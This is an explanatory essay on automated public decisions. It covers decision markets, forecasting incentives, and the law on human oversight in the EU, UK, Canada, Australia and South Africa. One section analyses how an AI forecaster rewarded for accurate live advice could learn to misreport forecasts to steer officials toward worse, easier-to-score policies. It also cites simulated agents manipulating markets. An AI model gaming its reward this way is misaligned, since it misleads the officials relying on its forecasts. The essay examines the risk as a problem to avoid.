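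The approval of an automatic rule matters a great deal, because nobody has to justify the rule again in each case. In Bangladesh, the approved plan for the Jamuna named the forecasts, the threshold and the known weaknesses of both. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt without seeing its central assumption. Errors also did more harm in Robodebt, where poor families were given debts they did not owe, than a false alarm would have done on the Jamuna, where a poor family would have received $53 it did not strictly need.

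The Royal Commission recommended creating a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed, explaining in plain language how the systems work, and publishing the systems' rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. Publishing the rule would probably have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who had done seasonal work could have spotted the mistake.

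Compensation has taken much longer than issuing the debts did. A first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. That is an average of A$3,800 each. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but payments to those who asked for an individual assessment will not start until mid-2028.

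## What happens to a forecast when it decides the policy

Bangladesh's flood trigger worked partly because forecasts do not affect the river. A forecast of a policy's effects is harder to trust when it also determines whether the government adopts that policy. Most research on this concerns decision markets, but several of the problems also affect AI systems.

### Binding and advisory markets

The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets in April 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he says it combines two older ideas, that speculative markets pool what many people know and that information is mainly valuable when it informs a particular decision. In *futarchy*, his version for governments, voters and their representatives choose the country's goals and how to measure them, and prices in a betting market determine which policies to adopt.

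The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) imagines a school board using prediction markets to choose a literacy programme. The board has $10 million to raise literacy scores by half a standard deviation in a year, and has shortlisted three programmes: daily tutoring for the weakest students, weekly tutoring for everyone, and paying students for good results. It opens a separate market for each. If the board adopts daily tutoring, a contract in that market pays $1 if scores rise by the target amount and nothing otherwise. A price of 70 cents means traders put the chance of success at about 70%. After two months of trading, the board adopts the programme with the highest price, cancels every trade in the other two markets and returns the money.

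This market is binding because, before trading starts, the board commits to following the prices. It is a form of automatic implementation, like a trigger that officials approve in advance. An advisory market uses the same contracts but leaves the board free to ignore the prices. Hanson has proposed both, along with an intermediate version in which a market can veto a bill that traders clearly expect to reduce national welfare.

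Someone has to define welfare in every version of futarchy. Hanson's *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* suggests one standard measure for most big decisions. Voters would then have to agree on a single formula covering everything from school results to fish deaths, and the market's forecasts would not cover anything the formula left out.

### How a correct forecast can favour a harmful policy

Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and national welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad times. A policy would lower it by 5 in either case. Leaders know more about the economy than forecasters do. They adopt the policy 90% of the time in good times, when they feel the country can bear the loss, and 10% of the time in bad times.

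The forecasters know the leaders' habits but not whether good or bad times are coming. They can work out that 90% of adoptions happen in good times and 90% of rejections in bad times. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore

welfare with the policy = 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91

welfare without the policy = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64

The policy appears to raise welfare by 27 points when it actually lowers it by 5. The timing of adoption adds 32 points to the comparison, and the policy's harm subtracts 5. If leaders decided by coin toss instead, adoption would not depend on the economy. The forecasts would then be 75 with the policy and 80 without it, correctly showing a loss of 5.

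A forecaster who answered 75 and 80 in the original case would score badly, because welfare averages 91 when these leaders adopt the policy. Checking the forecasts against later results would not reveal the problem either. The policy would still look beneficial if the leaders' habits were less lopsided, as long as they adopted it in more than about 56% of good times and less than 44% of bad times.

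Hanson calls this *decision selection bias*. He listed it as a potential problem in *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, where his examples of decisions included firing a chief executive. If a board keeps an unpopular boss, traders may infer that the directors have seen good sales figures. They will then forecast a higher share price if the boss stays, even if they think the boss is incompetent.

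This bias conflicts with human review, because the private knowledge that makes reviewers useful also makes the forecasts misleading. If a water board bans hosepipes only when its engineers are worried, a correct forecast will associate bans with shortages, which makes the bans look useless or harmful. The board can reduce the problem by telling the forecasters beforehand what the engineers know.

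### Hanson's reply

Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when traders set the price, new information then emerges, and someone uses that information to decide. A government can prevent this by letting people with the leaders' information trade, so that the price already reflects what the leaders know. It can announce exactly when it will decide, so that traders need not allow for later news. It can also let the price settle the matter, so that nobody's private information affects the choice.

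The welfare example shows why this would help. Traders who learn that times are good will forecast 95 with the policy and 100 without it. If they learn that times are bad, they will forecast 55 with it and 60 without it. The forecast is lower with the policy in both cases, so a binding market would reject it. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* also tests many possible relationships between the outcomes of two options and concludes that the problem is rare overall.

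The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that binding markets do not remove the bias. In one example, a market chooses which of two coins to flip, using contracts that pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect someone to discover its type before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will choose it, and those who bought B will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the market will choose A, and they will get their money back.

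Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment and revealed coin B's type 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders had priced B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but the closing prices were right. Dynomight then described a version in which the market might close on any day without warning, so a biased price could determine the decision. Hanson accepts that the price would be misleading in that case. He proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

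That seems to solve the coin problem, but only if no important news arrives between the final price and the decision. A school board could probably arrange that in August, but a finance ministry in a banking crisis could not. The Tony Blair Institute also recommends averaging prices over a period so that nobody can swing the result at the last minute, but a longer period allows more news to arrive during it.

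### The argument that futarchy is parasitic

According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a market in full control can create the bias by itself. In the essay's example, someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders know it would waste money, but if they believe that markets approve such things only when the economy is strong, they will expect high welfare whenever the bull is approved. They will bid up the contracts that depend on approval, and the higher price will get the bull approved.

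The belief needs no basis as long as traders share it. It can also work against good policies. For example, traders may take approval of a bailout as a sign that a crisis is coming, and so reject a bailout that would help. The essay calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on the state of the economy while the public pays for the bull.

This argument is weaker near the end of trading. Suppose approval contracts in the earlier example are priced at 91 and rejection contracts at 64. With such a wide gap, everyone can see that the policy will be approved whether times are good or bad, so approval no longer indicates good times and the approval contracts are worth only 75. A trader can also buy rejection contracts from 64 upwards until they cost more than approval contracts. The market then rejects the policy, and the trader owns contracts worth 80 on average. A reader commenting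 on *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* similarly argues that the incentive to overpay for an option disappears once your own bid could get it chosen.

The reply assumes that traders have the same information and that someone has enough money to move the price. The parasitic effect is more plausible when each trader has different evidence about the economy, because traders can then infer something about each other's beliefs from approval. A market also has the most information to pool under those conditions.

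There is little evidence on how often this happens. The essay points to markets in which Ford employees bet on whether car features would interest customers if Ford tested them. Prices for the less popular features seemed far too high, perhaps because traders assumed Ford would test only promising ideas. But Ford may have cancelled some of these markets instead of settling them at zero, so the prices may have been less wrong than they looked.

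### Why forecasters may lie

Selection bias can mislead a government even when every forecaster is honest. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that decision markets can also reward dishonesty. If the government always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can ensure that traders do best by stating what they believe. The government sees the result of only the option it picks, so it can't score forecasts about the others.

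Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company scores each forecast by the rule

score = 2 × probability given to the actual outcome − sum of the squares of all the probabilities

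and pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the last trader is honest, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, having added nothing to the wind forecast. If the trader claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9, or about 0.22, for correcting the solar forecast. The lie costs the trader nothing because nobody finds out how wind would have done. It leaves the company with the worse investment.

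Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a remedy. The company must give every option some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts, and pay traders according to

payment = score ÷ chance of selecting that option

Suppose the company chooses the favourite 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. An honest trader makes wind the favourite. The company then picks solar only 5% of the time, but pays 20 times as much when it does, so the trader still expects to earn 0.22. A trader who lies about wind also expects to earn 0.22 from solar, but loses 0.32 on average because the company sometimes chooses wind and scores the false forecast, for an overall loss of about 0.10.

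The same method works with any scoring rule that makes honesty the best strategy in ordinary forecasting. Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make honesty the best strategy in a decision market if some option has no chance of being chosen. Their results assume that traders care only about their average payments, have no other stake in the decision, and do not mislead others now to profit from a later trade.

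Weighting by the inverse of the chance also removes selection bias, provided that the chances are the known odds of a real lottery. Suppose the leaders in the welfare example used lotteries, with a 90% chance of adoption in good times and 10% in bad. Each adoption in bad times would count ten times, and each adoption in good times about 1.1 times. The weighted averages are 75 with the policy and 80 without it, the same as for a coin toss. The parasitic essay therefore overstates its case in saying that no payout structure can reveal a policy's effects while letting a government act on them. But the government has to follow the lottery even when the lottery picks the worse option.

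### What randomising costs a government

The water authority's three options had expected costs of £6 million for a hosepipe ban, £12 million for no action and £16 million for rationing. If the authority gives the two worse options some chance of selection, it pays more on average:

| Chance given to each worse option | Average extra cost per decision | Score multiplied by, if a worse option is chosen |
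|---|---|---|
| 5% | £800,000 | 20 |
| 1% | £160,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | £16,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering the chance of choosing a bad policy raises the most that the authority might owe traders, and this amount grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party.

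No insurer can cover the political risk of choosing a policy at random. If the authority gave each worse option a 1% chance, it would occasionally cut off people's water for part of the day when its own forecast favoured a hosepipe ban. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to sometimes hire the slower of two developers at random is "simply not credible". An elected politician would find such a promise even harder to keep.

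*Decision Selection Bias* suggests a version in which the government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, so it never has to adopt a policy that the market opposed. A reader of the post asks whether the market would need to depend on the random decision itself, and the welfare example suggests that it would. If traders make a single forecast of welfare after all rejections, the random ones reduce the false gain only from 27 to about 25.5. A separate forecast for the random rejections would be 96, compared with 91 after adoption, which shows that adoption actually lowers welfare by 5. Even then, the government learns nothing about good policies that the market wrongly rejects.

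Randomising can also make manipulation cheap if the payments are not weighted. In an example from the parasitic essay, two companies compete for a government contract, and bets count only in the 1% of cases that a coin toss decides. In the other 99%, officials cancel the bets but follow the prices 80% of the time. The worse company would lose its bets in only 0.5% of cases, so it could afford to risk about 158 times the contract's value on pushing up its own price. Weighting the payments would multiply its losses by 200 and reduce the amount it could afford to risk to about 0.8 times the contract's value. But honest traders would also have to prove they could cover losses 200 times as large, which would keep many of them out.

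Other methods avoid lotteries. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying for forecasts of related facts that the government can observe whichever option it picks. A government can also ask a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every option. Chen and colleagues show that the government can then set the payment so that the expert earns the most by recommending the option the government prefers. This may suit a government with one adviser, but it gives officials no forecasts to examine.

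### Forecasts that change the outcome

Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that affect what they predict, usually because people act on them. Suppose the water authority imposes a ban whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is above 8%, and a ban lowers the true chance from 12% to 4%. Any forecast above 8% leads to a ban and a true chance of 4%, while any other forecast leads to no ban and a true chance of 12%, so no forecast can be right.

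Scoring the system on whether shortages happen would therefore penalise it for useful warnings. A pair of conditional forecasts, such as a 12% chance of a shortage without a ban and a 4% chance with one, is correct whatever the authority does. But the authority can score only the forecast for the option it chooses, so Othman and Sandholm's problem applies here too.

Some forecasts come true because people believe them. If a government puts the risk of petrol stations running dry at 5%, drivers may stay calm and the risk may stay at 5%. If it puts the risk at 90%, drivers may rush to fill their tanks and raise the risk to 90%. Both forecasts would score well for accuracy, although the second would have caused the shortage.

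Retraining an AI system on the results of its own advice can make its forecasts worse. If the records omit which summers had bans, the system may learn that its warnings are usually false and lower its forecasts, which would prevent bans that are needed. Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid this problem, because a forecast of Tesla's deliveries is unlikely to change how many cars Tesla delivers.

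### Which problems affect an AI forecaster

The answer depends on how developers train and reward the system:

| Problem | AI trained only on questions with known answers | AI rewarded for accurate live advice | Trader in a decision market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption is a sign of other conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on the forecast changes the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering the decision can raise the reward | No | Yes | Yes |
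| Betting requires money | No | No | Yes |

Selection bias comes from the question and the data, not the forecaster's motives. When officials ask what welfare will be if leaders adopt the policy, an excellent model should forecast 91. Officials can instead ask what welfare would be if a coin toss had led to adoption, and give the model the information that leaders will use. An accurate forecast still requires good evidence about cause and effect.

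Rewards create this risk only if the forecasts can influence which result gets scored. A model trained on last year's questions has no such influence, because the events have already happened. The risk appears if a developer uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns higher rewards, and rewards the model for the accuracy of advice that officials follow. Under the scoring rule from the solar example, an honest forecast for a project with a 60% chance of success scores 0.52 on average. For a project with a 5% chance, it scores about 0.91, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. The model would therefore score higher if officials chose the worse project, and it could cause this by forecasting 0% for the better one. This would not require intent, because training could reinforce the pattern after it first occurred by chance.

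*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) tested learning agents in simulated decision markets. When the decision rule always picked the favourite, the agents could manipulate and exploit the market. A randomised rule gave them an incentive to report accurately. The result shows that the problem is not limited to people, but it does not show that today's language models distort policy forecasts, because the markets were simulated.

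Governments have a simpler safeguard with AI than with traders, who need a chance of profit to take part. A developer can train a model only on questions whose answers its forecasts cannot affect, then stop updating it. This avoids both the lottery and the incentive to steer the government's decisions. A supplier might still build a model that favours the supplier's own products. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for forecasters with a stake in the decision, but a government would first have to know what the stake was.

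### Decision markets in use

Some of the clearest real examples come from cryptocurrency. *Where are all the decision markets* describes MetaDAO, which uses futarchy to govern start-ups. A proposal passes only if traders expect it to raise the price of the start-up's token, a tradable digital asset. Another service, Combinator, lets anyone run similar markets. The Tony Blair Institute reported that, as of 2020, the blockchain organisation Gnosis was using the principles of futarchy to govern itself.

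A token's price is easy to observe, but it also moves with general news and sentiment, so a trader can be right about a proposal and still lose money. Few people know enough about one organisation's choices to bet on them, and attracting them can cost a lot. *Where are all the decision markets* suggests that AI forecasters could also trade and provide the first prices more cheaply. This is plausible given their recent accuracy at forecasting events.

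Cryptocurrency markets have not removed the need for human review either. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to get proposals approved without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that a secure system needs reviewers to screen proposals.

Hanson says that organisations have been reluctant to try decision markets because their decisions are usually political, though some trials have started in the last few years. Governments face another obstacle because a market produces a price without an explanation. An American agency that scrapped a safety rule because a contract traded at 70 cents would still have to explain to a court why the rule should go.

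## Where the law requires a human decision

The duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Some laws also require a person to decide, or at least to be available to step in. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or cutting benefits would usually have such effects.

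The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Governments mostly rely on the third. The authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A parliament can therefore remove officials from benefit decisions by statute.

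### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed much of an apparent loophole in Article 22, where the word "solely" seemed to let organisations avoid the rule by having a clerk act on a score produced by software. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

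The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in SCHUFA's reading of the law, under which only the bank's refusal would count as a decision. The bank would have to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so.

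An advisory system can therefore count as a decision-maker because of how people use it, whatever powers those people have on paper. The ruling was about contracts, but its reasoning seems to apply to benefits offices too. Poland's job centres, where clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's profiles, would probably have met the test. The argument would be much harder to make for Allegheny County, where the override rate was 39%.

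The court did not say how often people have to follow a score before they are drawing strongly on it. Any such figure would have the awkward effect of making the law more likely to treat a system's advice as a decision if the system is more accurate, because attentive reviewers rarely need to reject very accurate advice.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The three exceptions would stay, so the new structure would matter mainly in doubtful cases. A second change could have a larger effect, because it would let an organisation claim that a contract made automation necessary even if a person could have made the decision,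 as is nearly always the case.

The member states resisted the first change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop it. A later version from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions and seems to keep the Commission's point about contracts.

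The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree. The SCHUFA ruling would probably still apply under either version, since both keep the phrase the court interpreted.

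### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

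These rules generally don't require a person to make the decision. A system could approve benefit claims by default while an official watched and occasionally stopped one. The strictest rule applies when AI is used to identify people by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

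The Act also covers purely advisory systems. One that helps a public authority judge who is eligible for benefits is normally high-risk, even if a clerk decides every claim. A system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. Developers have to judge whether their system is exempt before it goes into use, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on how people use a score.

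The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, policing and migration (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
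| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU needed more time because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, according to dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The regulation also added two prohibited practices, which have applied since 2 December 2026, but its main effect on human oversight is the delay. Some public bodies may have even longer, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

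Once the duties apply, they will guarantee that an official can reject a recommendation, but the experiments with caseworkers and judges suggest that officials will not reliably reject the bad ones.

### Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom

Under section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and officials have no discretion or margin of assessment. Software could calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it could not decide whether hardship justified waiving the fee, no matter how accurate it was. Because the limit is set by an ordinary statute, parliament can make exceptions to it in other laws.

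Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whether a person must make the final decision depends on how much harm the decision could do. The directive took effect in 2019 and covers systems that assist federal officials as well as those that replace them. A department fills in a questionnaire about its project, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I, where the effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

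Level III begins above 50% of the maximum score. A department that has taken enough precautions, such as consulting experts and testing its data, gets a 15% reduction, which would move a project scoring 55% down to Level II. Precautions can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. That is reasonable if they work, but the department answers the questions about its own project.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced most of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may automate most significant decisions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, and these probably still affect decisions about disability benefits.

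The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Approval by a clerk who never looks at the scores should not count as meaningful involvement. Green complained that governments require meaningful involvement without defining it. The British definition is still partly open, because ministers can specify in regulations what qualifies.

### Australia after Robodebt

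In 2026 the Australian government announced a framework for automated decisions, three years after the Royal Commission into Robodebt asked it to consider one. Only some of the older statutes allow a department to use computer programs to make decisions, and they treat the result as the decision of the official in charge. The social security legislation has had such a clause for years, but the clause did not make the Robodebt debts lawful.

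Without a clause of this kind, a computer's output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter that appeared to let him off the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. After he paid, the tax office said the letter was a mistake, because an official had entered details into a template system without seeing the letter it produced. The Federal Court ruled by two to one that the office had made no decision to cancel the interest, since nobody had reached that conclusion in their own mind.

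The ruling protects governments from their own software but disadvantages people who rely on official letters. It also shows why a legislature that wants automatic implementation has to say who is responsible for the software's output.

From 10 December 2026, a separate change to Australian privacy law will require government agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision, so a system described as advisory may still be covered.

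### The South African grant case

South African courts are considering whether a government can exclude human judgement because it has too many cases. About 8 million people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23) a month. Regulations from 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the software's decision as final, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The software checks government databases and bank accounts, and could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

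In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) that several of the rules, including those behind the bank and database checks, were unconstitutional. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The checks were a problem because they excluded people the grant was meant to help. Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

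The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis", according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. If officials spent five minutes a month on each person, they would need 1.25 million hours a month, which is the work of about 8,300 officials at 150 hours each. Checking only the roughly 6.5 million people who do not receive the grant would take about 3,600 officials.

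The argument is therefore strong against having a person decide every case. It is weaker against having a person decide disputed cases, and weakest against letting people apply at an office, where a clerk could type their details into the same system.

The government also said that people wrongly excluded could appeal and have their information corrected. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the challengers put the databases' error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals fail. If both figures are right, appeals probably correct few of the errors, although people who appeal may differ from those who do not.

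The judgment was still pending on 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The delay also affects general policy. The social development department has designed a permanent system of income support around the grant, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the ruling. The department still aims to submit the policy to the cabinet for final approval by the end of March 2027, unless the ruling requires further changes.

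### Individual rights and general policy

Nearly all these rules protect individuals from decisions made about them personally. They are much less relevant to an AI system that recommends a budget, a tax rate or a hosepipe ban. The table applies them to a hosepipe ban covering a whole district, ignoring which country the district is in.

| Rule | When a person has to be involved | Does it cover a district-wide hosepipe ban? |
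|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision about someone is solely automated and no exception applies | No, unless the ban depends on processing data about individuals |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system is high-risk | Only if the software is a safety component of the water supply |
| Germany, section 35a | Officials have discretion, or no law permits automation | Probably, if the authority issues the ban as an administrative act |
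| Canada's directive | The system is at Level III or IV | No, because the directive covers decisions about an agency's clients |
| UK, 2025 Act | Someone asks for human intervention, or stricter rules on sensitive data apply | No, for the same reason as the GDPR |

Germany is the exception. German districts often restrict watering during droughts through a "general order", which the law classes as an administrative act even though it applies to everyone in the area. Deciding whether and when to impose one involves discretion, so section 35a would seem to require that an official make the decision. The section would not apply to a national regulation, which is a different kind of legal instrument.

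Older principles of administrative law fill part of the gap. When a statute gives someone discretion, English courts expect that person to exercise it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister, though entitled to take advice, had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

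The same reasoning could apply to a minister who always adopts a model's recommendation, and it does not depend on personal data. Under the Water Industry Act, an English water company may ban hosepipe use "if it thinks" a serious shortage threatens. If its software issued the ban automatically, the company might struggle to show a court that anyone had thought a shortage threatened. The American ruling on the humanities grants rested partly on a similar principle, since Congress had given the agency's chairperson, not DOGE, the power to end them.

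These principles only stop officials from giving away a power that the legislature meant them to use. If the legislature itself gives the power to a system, whether it may do so is a constitutional question.

### Delegating rule-making to a system

Under a 1928 test, the US Congress may let others make rules only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning can pass this test, because an algorithm's mathematical objective is more precise than many instructions the courts have accepted, such as one to regulate in the public interest.

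The Supreme Court has been more suspicious of giving public power to private parties. In 1936 it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for their competitors. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm is different because it has no business interests to favour, and compare it to a measuring instrument that officials choose and control. Their argument is more convincing for a model that an agency builds itself than for one it buys from a company with other customers.

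A recent case suggests that the Supreme Court would allow a good deal of automation. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld the levy that pays for telephone and internet subsidies. Each quarter a private company forecasts how much money the subsidies will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the forecast to set the levy. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the figures count as approved. The court still ruled, six to three, that the commission had kept control. The case involved no AI, but a forecast from an AI model would probably not have changed the result.

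Critics of automated rule-making worry more about losing agencies' judgement and reasoning than about whether it would pass the constitutional test. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, point out that legislatures delegate to agencies because of their expertise and ability to respond to new circumstances. An agency that passes its judgement on to software weakens the case for giving it that power. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that having to explain a rule also helps the people who write it, because it makes them check whether the rule serves its purpose.

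The water authority's calculation shows the strength and the limit of Coglianese and Lehr's position. "Minimise the expected cost of shortages" is an intelligible principle, but the recommendation also depends on the figure for the cost of a shortage. Officials who choose that figure in public delegate little more than arithmetic, but if they leave it at the supplier's default, the supplier has made the policy. A court that looked only at the objective would miss this.

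### Judging a system by how open it is to scrutiny

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American law should pay more attention to whether outsiders can understand what the government has done. He calls this *scrutability*, meaning that people should be able to see the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision and tell who is responsible for it. In the humanities grants case, people could do neither until the court forced the government to release its documents.

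Caputo argues that the usual way of holding agencies to account, adding more procedure, has itself made government hard to follow. A recent change to one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Meanwhile, federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. He thinks AI could help courts and the public search such records and test the assumptions in them, and he wants three changes to the law:

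- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, its versions, and how they tested and monitored it.
- An agency would have to go through a new legal procedure if updating a model amounted to changing the rule that the model applies.
- Courts would defer to an agency if it had audited its system to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and not simply because it had expertise.

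The rule on updates addresses a problem that older law handles badly. Suppose a water board holds a public consultation and then approves a trigger that starts a hosepipe ban whenever the forecast risk of a shortage passes 8%. A year later, the supplier updates the model, which raises every forecast by two percentage points. The trigger's wording is the same, but a summer that the old model put at 7% now brings a ban. If the new forecasts are better calibrated, the board may well want the extra bans, but under Caputo's proposal it might have to say so publicly and consult again.

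Deference to audits looks most promising for benefits and other decisions that agencies make in large numbers, because one audit can cover thousands of cases and the agency can compare many of the results with what it later learns. For a one-off major policy, an audit could check the model's data, past forecasts and arithmetic. It could not establish that £100 million was the right price to put on a shortage, although the file would show who chose that figure.

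## Where a citizens' assembly fits in a forecasting workflow

Before the forecasting starts, a citizens' assembly can help a water authority decide how much the public should pay to avoid a shortage. Its members can also examine the forecasts and meet again after a policy takes effect to judge how it went.

### How an assembly works

Organisers usually choose the members through two lotteries, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). They invite a random sample of the population, then draw the members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, income and similar characteristics. They need the second draw because people who accept are not typical. For example, if half the public worries about droughts but 70% of those who accept do, the organisers can limit worried people to half the places, but they cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded,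 such as having free weekends.

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to advise on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Its 108 members matched the population in demographics and in their level of concern about climate change, according to the assembly's report, *The path to net zero*. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that they met over six weekends in 2020 and heard 47 speakers, then discussed the evidence and voted on recommendations. The Institute for Government notes that independent facilitators, not the commissioning body, run such discussions.

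Assemblies have roughly 20 to 200 paid members, who typically meet for at least five or six days over three to six months, according to DemNext's *Impact Report 2025* (2025). Their recommendations do not have to be unanimous. Some members may support a measure while others merely accept it, and a good report records who disagreed and why. Unlike a poll, an assembly shows what people think after they have studied a question, which may differ from what the wider public thinks.

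### Setting goals before the forecast

At this stage members need to know what a shortage would be like and what people would have to do under each measure. They might hear from a hospital manager, a river ecologist and the owner of a car wash. The members produce goals, limits and trade-offs, which officials have to turn into numbers.

Researchers at Britain's Energy Demand Research Centre (EDRC) found this conversion difficult when they ran a citizens' panel on energy use. *More art than science* (2025) explains that nobody could meaningfully answer questions such as what share of the country should be vegetarian by 2050. So the researchers made flashcards showing different levels of change, for instance in where food comes from, and members picked cards to build a scenario. More restricted choices produced data that suited the model better but revealed less about members' reasons.

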